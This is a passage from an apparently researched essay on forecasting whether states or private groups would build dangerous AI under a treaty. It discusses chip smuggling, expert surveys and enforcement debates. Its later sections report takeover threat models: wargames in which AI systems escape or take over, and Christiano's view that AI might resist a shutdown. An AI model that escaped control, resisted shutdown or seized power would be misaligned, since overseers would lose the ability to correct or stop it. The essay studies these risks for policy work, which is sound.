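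His customers had mixed results. Libya bought much of what it needed but never got a working enrichment plant, and it gave up the programme in December 2003, soon after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Iran built a large enrichment industry from his designs. Koch reports Montgomery's view that foreign help is often counterproductive because the parts are poor, and that countries that failed, such as Libya and Iraq, had plenty of help. Even with good components, a country still needed engineers who knew how to make a plant run.

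### Export controls on AI chips

The closest AI precedent is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. The United States introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based this estimate on two ways of measuring the same flow.

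Epoch first looked at chips leaving the legal market. It collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of chips to a front company, and the Singaporean firm Megaspeed appears to have imported about 50,000 more chips than its data centres contain. Epoch then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

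A rough version of the calculation shows that the estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that comes to light. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, about 190,000 H100-equivalents remain. Applying Epoch's median figure of 80% for the accuracy of reports leaves 153,000. If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, which is also Epoch's median, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch's simulation, which draws each input at random from a range, gives a median of 530,000 for this method. But if only 10% of smuggling comes to light, the rough estimate rises to 1.5 million, and at 60% it falls to 255,000.

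Epoch based its assumed 25% detection rate partly on tax evasion, where it puts the rate at 25%, and on corporate fraud, where the rate is about 33%. The smuggling estimate depends on this assumption, so it can't be used as evidence of how often investigators find hidden chips. The rate also includes chips discovered long after they arrived, but the useful number for a treaty would be the share found in time.

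The second method starts from the Chinese market, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would sell 120,000 chips in total. Epoch then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which brought the median estimate to about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch combined the results of the two methods by averaging random draws from both, giving more weight to the first.

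The two methods are only partly independent, since several cases appear in both. The estimate from the sellers' side also draws on a model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the median for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. That is close to Epoch's 169,000, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

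According to Epoch's median estimates, the smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips grew by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Prosecutors have since disrupted several large operations. Epoch thinks this may reduce smuggling, but its figures stop at the end of 2025.

Even with smuggling on this scale, the controls probably kept China's stock of chips well below what Chinese companies would have bought without them, though no one has measured the difference. At the end of 2025, China had about a tenth of the world's stock. Evidence from CNAS suggests that Chinese demand for foreign chips was strong, since only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

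Enforcement also had little funding. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the American agency responsible had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. Sellers relabelled shipments as tea or toys. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia carried out an inspection to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

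The United States imposed these controls alone, and China doesn't help enforce them. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, and CNAS found 132 listings for them on three online marketplaces. If China joined an agreement, it would have to outlaw that trade and admit inspectors, which should reduce smuggling by private firms. But researchers who count sellers would miss a covert state project, because it wouldn't advertise. Such a project could also take chips that Chinese companies already own instead of smuggling them in.

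### Which of these cases resemble AI?

A forecaster who uses the NPT as a reference class has to decide which members to count. Five serious cheats among more than 180 members is under 3%, but if only 40 of those members could realistically have built a bomb (an illustrative figure), the rate is 12.5%. An AI agreement would depend on a few very capable members, so the higher rate is the better starting point. Even that may be too low, because the NPT allowed the five leading states to keep their weapons, while MIRI's draft would require the leaders to stop. The biological convention is closer to MIRI's draft in that respect, and one of its three sponsors cheated.

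| Case | What a forecaster can take from it | Where the likeness to AI breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | How often members of a verified agreement cheat, and how often they succeed | Uranium and plutonium have no rival use as valuable as that of AI chips |
| Biological Weapons Convention | What a great power may do under an unverified agreement | Laboratories for biological weapons need far less equipment than data centres |
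| Chemical Weapons Convention | How well inspectors account for declared stocks | Owners had little wish to keep old chemical weapons, whereas AI earns money |
| Aum Shinrikyo | What a rich private group can do without state help | The sect had to make each dose, whereas anyone can copy a stolen model |
| Khan network | How far smuggled equipment and designs advance a state programme | A finished model runs without the engineers who trained it |
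| Chip export controls | How many AI chips leak through lightly funded controls | The receiving state tolerated the trade and had signed nothing |

The most encouraging part of the nuclear record is the control of materials. Chips resemble enriched uranium in that few plants make them and large quantities are hard to hide. Research on better AI methods is more like designing a warhead, which a small team can do in secret. Unlike enriched uranium, a fixed number of chips becomes more powerful as methods improve, so a safeguard that worked for fifty years on uranium could become ineffective on chips within ten.

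The precedents for small groups are too reassuring, because AI models can be copied. Libya had the parts but lacked the skill to use them, and Aum Shinrikyo couldn't scale up its chemistry. Those failures are a fair guide to how a group might fare if it tried to train its own model, but they are much less relevant to a group that steals one, because the skill is already in the file. Allison and Herzog worry that AI could weaken the skill barrier even for nuclear weapons, by supplying the practical know-how that weapons programmes used to get only from experienced people.

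Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in what counts as success. Nine nuclear states instead of twenty is a good result, because the world has so far survived having nine. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, the same result for AI would be a complete failure. As an illustration, suppose that ten states outside the leading group could each start a project, and that Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures are independent yearly chances that a state does so. Without a treaty, at least one of the ten would almost certainly start within a decade. If a treaty cut each state's chance almost sixfold, the probability that at least one starts in that time would still be about 68%. A project that starts may not finish, since most nuclear programmes never produced a bomb, so the result would then depend on whether the treaty's members find the project and stop it.

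## How do experts arrive at their numbers?

Forecasters usually start with a historical rate, adjust it for what is different about the new case, imagine the ways the event could happen, and combine their estimate with other people's.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a capable member of an AI agreement will cheat. She starts with the illustrative 12.5% for capable members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or odds of 1 to 7. She thinks AI's commercial value doubles the odds, to 2 to 7. She also thinks inspectors can track chips more easily than nuclear research, so she cuts the odds by a quarter, to 1.5 to 7. Her estimate is then 1.5/8.5, or about 18%. Both adjustments are her own judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

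A second way to estimate the probability is to imagine how the event could happen. The forecaster lists the steps that must all occur, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have occurred, and multiplies the probabilities. Rose Hadshar reports an example by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power and do great damage by 2070. He gave 65% to such systems being possible and affordable, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and 65% to some of the unsafe ones seeking power with serious effects. The product is about 14%. Someone who put each step ten percentage points higher would get 25%, so people who nearly agree about every step can still reach very different final estimates.

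The product also gives the probability of only one path. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the steps by which an armed group might train dangerous AI still has to estimate separately the chance that the group steals a finished model.

### A workshop, step by step

Researchers have developed procedures for collecting such judgements from a group. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant that doesn't push the group towards consensus.

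*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop that used the protocol. Participants considered whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI system able to speed up research on AI methods tenfold. They had to assume that someone in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

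The organisers listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 came. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on American AI policy, with experience in places such as the Department of Defense and the CIA. The workshop then went as follows:

1. A professional forecaster trained the participants in expressing uncertainty as numbers, and the organisers settled unclear points in the definitions.
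2. Each participant privately wrote down a probability and the reasons for it.
3. The organisers showed everyone's answers under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
4. Participants saw data on 35 past American innovations and could revise again.
5. They discussed their disagreements and gave final forecasts, which the organisers averaged.

Estimates based on historical data depend heavily on the reference class. The government led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% of ambitious scientific projects and 78% of very expensive ones. Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five classes. A statistical tool that weighted them equally gave an estimate of 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

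The participants ended well below that, averaging 34% overall, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy experts at 40%. Participants thought rivalry with China might push the government to act, but also that AI might advance too fast for the government to keep up and that politicians would prefer to leave development to companies.

Each participant also gave a 90% interval. This is an odd request for an event that will either happen or not, so the organisers told participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information and give the range in which they thought that forecaster's answer would fall. The average range was 11% to 61%. Most of the final disagreement existed before the discussion, which hardly changed anyone's forecast.

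The organisers checked whether each participant's probabilities were consistent, a check that would also be useful for estimates about treaties. Besides the overall probability of a government project, they asked separately about five forms it could take, such as a consortium of laboratories or a single contractor. The five probabilities should add up to the overall one. They did so to within a percentage point for ten of the eleven participants, and were off by eight points for the other.

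### What the large surveys asked

The workshop wasn't about independent actors, and the larger surveys mostly concern harm from AI, whoever builds it. The best-known early one is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. FRI studies how to make and test forecasts. Over four months, 169 people estimated the chances of different catastrophes, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts and the others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions.

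Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. FRI rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, on the theory that careful people would approach the same answer. According to Hadshar, the participants who predicted others best also gave lower estimates of the risk. But superforecasters had an advantage mainly in predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may have known.

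The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey FRI ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. As in the tournament, one question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time, FRI asked for the probability under two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives median answers.

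| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts surveyed in 2026 thought rapid progress would multiply the risk by about five in the longer run. Their estimates look a little lower than those from 2022, since they put the risk by 2100 at 10% even with rapid progress. But FRI recruited the two groups differently and only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022, so the difference may not reflect a change of opinion.

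The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and errors in systems such as power grids. Many of the AI systems involved would be far less capable than those a treaty on superintelligence is meant to stop, so the 62% can't be used as the chance of dangerous AI.

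Neither the 2022 tournament nor the published results of the 2026 panel separate independent actors from licensed companies or specify how rules would be enforced, so forecasters had to make their own assumptions about regulation. Some participants in 2022 expected regulation to reduce the risk, and others expected it to fail. In 2026, some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed 10% of humanity. A forecaster who estimates a 10% risk might therefore think the danger is moderate, or think it is enormous but expect governments to deal with most of it.

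On the panel's only reported question about government limits, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. FRI didn't ask the panel how likely a catastrophe would be if such a restriction were imposed.

Medians also leave out how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

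### One survey that compared two policies

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the University of Queensland, came closer to the comparison a treaty negotiator needs. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

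The highest of the five levels, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The average probabilities fell considerably with mitigation:

| Source of the catastrophe | No new measures | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
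| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These reductions are large, but nobody knows what policy would produce them. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigation short so that arbitrary details wouldn't sway the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured company safety tests and another a treaty with inspectors. Saeri and colleagues also can't tell whether estimates for the highest risks fell most because those risks are easier to reduce or because the estimates started higher.

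The study didn't assess independent actors separately either. Its category of cyberattacks and weapons combines state weapons programmes with individuals who misuse ordinary AI products, which an agreement might affect very differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, adds that the world might still be at risk if one country regulated dangerous AI and others didn't. The experts weren't asked how much international coordination would help.

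These probabilities are much higher than FRI's, partly because the threshold is far lower. They are also averages instead of medians. If nine people give 1% and a tenth person gives 90%, the median is 1% and the average is 9.9%. The experts didn't need a record of accurate forecasting to be included, and people who worry most about a risk may be more likely to specialise in it.

### Asking the same people with and without safeguards

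No published survey seems to have asked experts how likely an independent actor is to build dangerous AI with and without a treaty. The closest example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. It asked how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

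Participants first estimated the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. Participants then supposed that AI had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and the median rose to 1.5%, according to the study's abstract. Finally, they supposed that governments and companies had also put specific protections in place, including safeguards on the AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an overview of the study, reports that the experts' estimates then fell back to near the starting level.

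Two features of this design would also work in a survey about a treaty. Each person answered every question, so the estimated effect of the safeguards didn't come from comparing optimists with pessimists. The researchers also specified both the danger and the protections, so critics can dispute the effect of DNA screening in particular, which a vague phrase such as "pragmatic mitigation" wouldn't allow.

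The fall from 1.5% is only what experts believe, so if they overrate DNA screening, their forecasts will overstate how much it reduces the risk. A question about a treaty would also be harder to write than one about a screening rule, because a treaty's effect depends on who joins and whether members punish cheating. If the question supposes that the United States and China have signed a treaty, some experts might infer that a terrible accident had frightened the two countries into signing, and raise their estimate of the danger. The question could avoid this by describing the same state of AI with and without the agreement.

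Forecasters can also say in advance how new evidence would change their estimates. In the pilot survey for METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a rapid acceleration in AI progress, given several hypothetical test results. A similar survey about treaties could ask how estimates would change if inspectors found most, or hardly any, of the computing clusters that a test team had hidden.

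### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think there are only three ways to justify such an estimate, and that all three fail.

Nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened, so forecasters can't estimate its probability by counting past cases, the way insurers do with car accidents. They also have no reliable theory of technological progress and politics to calculate from. Astronomers do have one for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. Forecasters of AI risk therefore rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter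 of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

They also deny that a good record on other questions would tell us whom to trust. Suppose two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Their answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. With a common scoring rule, the average gap is roughly 0.0001 points per question, while luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.3. It would take something like 100 million forecasts to show reliably who was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers throughout her career without noticeably damaging her record.

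This calculation assumes that the rare events are mixed in with ordinary ones. If someone gave 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none happened, the exaggeration would be fairly clear, because if her figures were right, the chance of none happening would be under 1%. But a forecaster who passed this test on events such as plane crashes and bank failures could still be wrong about superintelligence, so their first objection would remain.

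Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and those who fear catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that governments need to justify restrictions to the citizens who lose by them, and that a guess isn't a justification. They think limits on AI development would probably increase the risk, so they want governments to reject such limits and choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible.

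One reader of their essay replied that it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. A government that declines to act is also relying on a judgement about the danger, even if nobody has put a number on it.

Another reader objected that a government can't learn from a single probability of doom what any policy would achieve. It would need to know how much the policy changes that probability, compared with a clear baseline in which nobody acts. The reader doubted that such a baseline exists for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a good product. This seems less of a problem for a treaty, because companies would continue their ordinary safety work with or without one. The comparison would be based on whether governments have promised each other to limit AI.

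The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that estimates about independent actors concern the building of dangerous AI, not extinction. Much of what leads up to building it has precedents. States have run secret weapons programmes, smugglers have moved AI chips, and inspectors have sometimes found hidden plants. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because people can check them and forecasters can build up a record. Their objection is most convincing for the last step, from an uncontrolled superintelligence to catastrophe. A forecaster can leave that step out by estimating only the chance that somebody builds AI of a stated capability.

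Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, and in another project by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20% while a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. But there is some evidence that forecasts move when good data arrive. In 2025, the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. After forecasters had seen the results and each other's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together, according to FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. No comparable trial exists for inspections of AI chips.

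Using words instead of numbers would also cause problems. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* cites research showing that people attach very different probabilities to words such as "plausible" and "unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of doom and considered herself an optimist. But readers can see that 15% is higher than 3%, while they can't tell whether one expert's "plausible" means a higher probability than another's "conceivable".

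### What distorts the answers

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change people's estimates. When FRI surveyed the public for the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% with one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million with another. Most people have no settled opinion about such small probabilities, so their answers depend largely on how the question is asked.

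Reports can also change the meaning of experts' answers. FRI asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. A report gave this as the probability of rapid progress. FRI corrected the wording after criticism, according to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel. The expected share and the probability can be very different. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

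Journalists also have trouble with definitions that include several kinds of harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that AI acquires dangerous weapons abilities or does damage on a scale that might kill millions. The experts had instead estimated the chance of a catastrophe arising from such abilities, and the definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses with no deaths.

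A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because an invasion followed by a break is only one way a break could happen. Psychologists call this the conjunction error. A drug cartel that hires disillusioned engineers, buys smuggled chips and trains a superintelligence in the jungle is easier to picture than "a group outside the agreement" training one, but it must be less likely because the cartel is only one such group.

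Breaking a question into parts can cause the opposite problem. A forecaster who thinks separately about a cartel, a sect, a runaway company and a hostile state may give each a probability of a few percent and reach a total she would have rejected if asked for it directly. Asking for both the parts and the total, as the workshop did, reveals any inconsistency, although it doesn't show which answer is better.

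Estimates about AI treaties are also weak because few people know all the relevant fields. Judging a covert project requires knowing how companies train AI, how chips reach their buyers, and how inspectors and intelligence services work. The 11 people at the workshop included one expert in the technical side of AI, and the others mostly knew forecasting or the American government. A specialist in one field may not know important facts from another, such as how quickly AI methods improve or how often governments ignore evidence of cheating.

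The few people who do know the subject tend to read the same papers and attend the same meetings. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This limits what a larger survey can achieve. If n people's errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one person's, is

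√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If experts' errors were independent, averaging 11 people's estimates would reduce the typical error to 30% of one person's, and averaging 272 would reduce it to 6%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), averaging 11 estimates would reduce it to 74%, and averaging 272 only to 71%. A survey of treaty experts would therefore gain more from adding a few people with different training, such as former weapons inspectors or customs investigators, than from adding another hundred AI researchers.

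## Why do the answers depend on the enforcement assumed?

People who disagree about whether someone would build dangerous AI despite a treaty are often picturing different treaties. One imagines frightened governments that would bomb a violator's data centre, while another imagines an agreement that the next president abandons. Each may be right about the treaty they have in mind. To compare their estimates, a reader needs to know which enforcement regime each person assumes, how likely they think that regime is, and what they expect independent actors to do under it. Few people give numbers for the last two.

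### What each position takes for granted

MIRI's Technical Governance Team assumes that leaders already believe superintelligence would probably kill everybody. In its post on covert projects, MIRI admits that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist today. It thinks this would change if leaders came to share even a fraction of its concern, so the post examines whether verification would work, not whether governments would accept it. MIRI expects that governments this frightened would spend billions on better checks, and would turn to more invasive ones if doubts remained. Under what MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint", they would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that couldn't show it had stopped, even at the risk of retaliation.

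The paper predicts that under those conditions inspectors would find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, and that the remainder would probably be too small to be a major concern. Its optimism about covert projects therefore depends on leaders becoming that convinced, and it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The AI Futures Project assumes less fear and more cheating. In its scenario, China signs because the deal benefits it, and cheats when it would gain from cheating. Astral Codex Ten explains that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit it. The project puts the chance that Plan A, or something like it, happens at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of the chance of adoption once, so the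 range isn't settled. Even if Plan A happens, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

The project's figures for hidden chips assume that the United States carries out the plan competently. The project estimates at most a one-in-five chance of this happening. The phrase "something like it" may also cover badly run versions of the plan, for which the figures wouldn't hold.

Kokotajlo adds that estimates for different regimes should rise and fall together. Someone who believes that a covert project with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years should also believe that today's leading companies, with far more chips, could do it in months. Anyone who is pessimistic about covert projects therefore has reason to be pessimistic about having no agreement too.

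Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect Trump to negotiate a deal directly with Xi after an AI incident kills people on a large scale, such as a month-long blackout that affects 93 million people and kills two million. The brothers founded the company Gladstone AI and wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government commissioned. On the podcast *Doom Debates*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because two-thirds of the Senate would have to vote for it. Under a direct deal, the United States would still have to confirm that China had stopped, and he says the technology to do this doesn't exist yet.

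The apparent conflict with MIRI arises mostly because the two are discussing different dates. MIRI asks what determined governments could build, while the Harrises ask what would be ready on the day a deal is signed. Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, so an emergency deal signed next month would begin almost unverified, whatever its text said.

In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and recently headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he expects some response, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies. He gives no number for that case, so we can't calculate how much he thinks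 policy would reduce the risk. He warns that any such number is a subjective opinion and depends on what people do. His estimate covers takeover by any AI system, not only systems built by independent actors.

Christiano thinks governments have to build the ability to stop AI projects before they need it. He argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, and he thinks AI systems could have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. If he is right, the AI as well as its owners might resist a government's attempt to close a project. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management to slow down when it matters most. He wants coordination ranging from transparency and shared safety standards to agreements between countries.

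Other people expect states to cheat on any agreement they sign. MIRI quotes a blunt version: "China always breaks its word on international agreements!" A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes a more careful case, which applies to any two rivals. Each can gain power by building an AI more capable than would be best for both. The rival that cheats gets all of the advantage, but everyone shares the added danger. The commenter says that if governments think AI is more dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit and then break that one too.

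This case assumes that a slightly better model is always only slightly more dangerous. If the danger instead jumps at some unknown point, even a small violation could be fatal, and the temptation to cheat is much weaker. Setting the limit far below that point, as MIRI proposes, brings the temptation back, although the first violations would be harmless. The commenter also describes only an incentive to cheat, which inspections and penalties might outweigh.

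| Position | Enforcement assumed | Chance that it comes about | Independent actors under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Verified agreement that members also enforce on outsiders, by force if necessary | Words: no will today, but convinced leaders would agree | Number for missed chips (10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents); words for the risk they pose |
| AI Futures Project | Verified deal between the United States and China, competently run, with a China that cheats when it pays | Number: 5–20% | Number: around 20% that a covert project overtakes the members or forces them to act within ten years |
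| Jeremie and Edouard Harris | Emergency deal between two presidents, with no ratified treaty | Words: they expect it after a deadly incident | Words: nobody can yet confirm that China has stopped |
| Christiano | Two cases: the fastest possible development, and realistic policy | No estimate of either | Number for takeover by any AI in the first case (about 50%); words in the second |
| The sceptical commenter | Any limit on capability that two rivals agree | Takes the signatures as given | Words: each side has an incentive to exceed the limit |

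### Would governments that sign also enforce?

MIRI's position relies on an argument from political will. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the fullest version. Leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them too would have no reason to build it in secret and strong reasons to stop others, so they would sign a treaty sincerely and help enforce it. On this view, anyone who imagines a world with such a treaty should also imagine members determined to make it work.

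In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who expect a country to defect are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Such leaders might well take the risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe the evidence points to near-certain death. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because it understands that nobody would win. They accept that some governments may still misjudge the danger, and say an alliance of powerful countries should then make it clear that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for limited force.

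The precedent is weaker for a dispute between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The North Korean example is also mixed, because fear of destruction has stopped North Korea from using its bombs but didn't stop it from building them.

A simple model shows how much a government must fear disaster for the argument to hold. Suppose that the first of two rival governments to build superintelligence gains 10 and the other loses 10, but that each loses 90 if the system kills everyone. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and racing doesn't change the chance of disaster. The table gives one government's expected result, using these invented values.

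| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Both keep the agreement | It cheats alone | Its rival cheats alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |
| 95% | 0 | −85 | −86 | −85.5 |

When the chance of disaster is 5%, the government prefers the agreement to a race, but it would do even better if it alone cheated. Only inspections and penalties can prevent that. Once the chance of disaster passes 10%, the government no longer gains by cheating.

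At 20%, the government no longer wants to cheat on a rival that complies, but it would rather race than wait if it suspects that its rival is already building. So even frightened governments need inspectors to reassure them that their rivals are complying. At 95%, racing is hardly better than waiting, so suspicion does much less harm. The argument from will is therefore convincing for leaders who become as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares, but much less so for those who share only the "fraction" of the concern that MIRI hopes would be enough.

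The AI Futures Project has run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. In one of them, the AI systems at several companies warned that they probably couldn't make their successors safe and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster, because otherwise somebody else would win.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in about four other games, the players agreed to shut down AI progress and closed most of the data centres, usually too late to catch an AI that had already escaped. The United States, China or both still kept a covert project running on smuggled chips, even though the players had just seen the danger for themselves. The rate of cheating should be calculated from the games that ended in an agreement, not from all hundred games, and Kokotajlo doesn't say how many ended in one. Players also risk nothing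 by cheating in an exercise, which may make them more willing to cheat than real governments.

A country may also sign more because of the terms it bargained for than because it fears the danger. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he expects Washington to find those concessions unacceptable. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. If negotiators did find terms both sides accepted, each might have signed for those terms, and we couldn't infer from the signatures that either would go to war to uphold the agreement.

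The people who sign also have their own interests. One reader of the Plan A announcement objected that the plan treats China as a single actor, when it would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer but reduce the power of Xi and his inner circle relative to those citizens. The reply was that these leaders would be in greater danger if the United States won the race, and might be killed. That reason to sign lasts only while they expect to lose the race.

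Even two sincere governments may disagree about a particular case. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI systems to learn continually on the job, which also breaks many existing safety techniques. American officials find this alarming, but the Chinese regulator thinks it is fine. The United States could threaten to destroy China's data centres, but it would probably lose its own as a result, so the threat might not be credible. It would then be left with tariffs, export controls and diplomatic snubs. Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to have such serious consequences, because otherwise governments would threaten it over trade disputes. But members may then tolerate a series of steps, none of which seems grave enough to punish.

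An agreement can also end when leaders change. The AI Futures Project ran about ten games that began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A. These went better on average than the others. But in roughly two of them, the players limited computing power without checking what companies used it for, and made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, and AI systems eventually took over. If each change of president had a 15% chance of ending an agreement (a number invented for illustration), the chance that it had ended would be 28% after two changes and 56% after five.

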